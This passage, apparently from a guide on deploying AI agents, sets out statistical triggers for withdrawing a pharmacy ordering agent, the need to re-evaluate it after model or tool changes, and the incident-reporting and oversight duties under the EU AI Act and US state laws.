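Before the launch, the deployer also writes down the conditions for ending it. A serious breach should stop the agent at once, whatever its average record. For minor errors, the trigger should allow for chance. With a true error rate of 1%, the pharmacy would expect three errors in 300 orders, and seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time. Seven is therefore a reasonable trigger for going back to drafts, whereas four would send back an acceptable agent about a third of the time.

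The agent should also go back to an earlier stage whenever it gets a new version of the model, further fine-tuning, a new tool or a new kind of order, because the existing evidence came from a different system or a different domain. The pharmacy has to keep enough trained staff to place orders by hand. Otherwise it may be unable to withdraw the agent when the conditions for withdrawal are met.

### Legal duties

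Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, under an amendment made in July 2026.

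State laws in the US mostly deal with large developers. California requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws sets an acceptable failure rate for a pharmacy or a law firm, so the deployer still has to choose and defend one.
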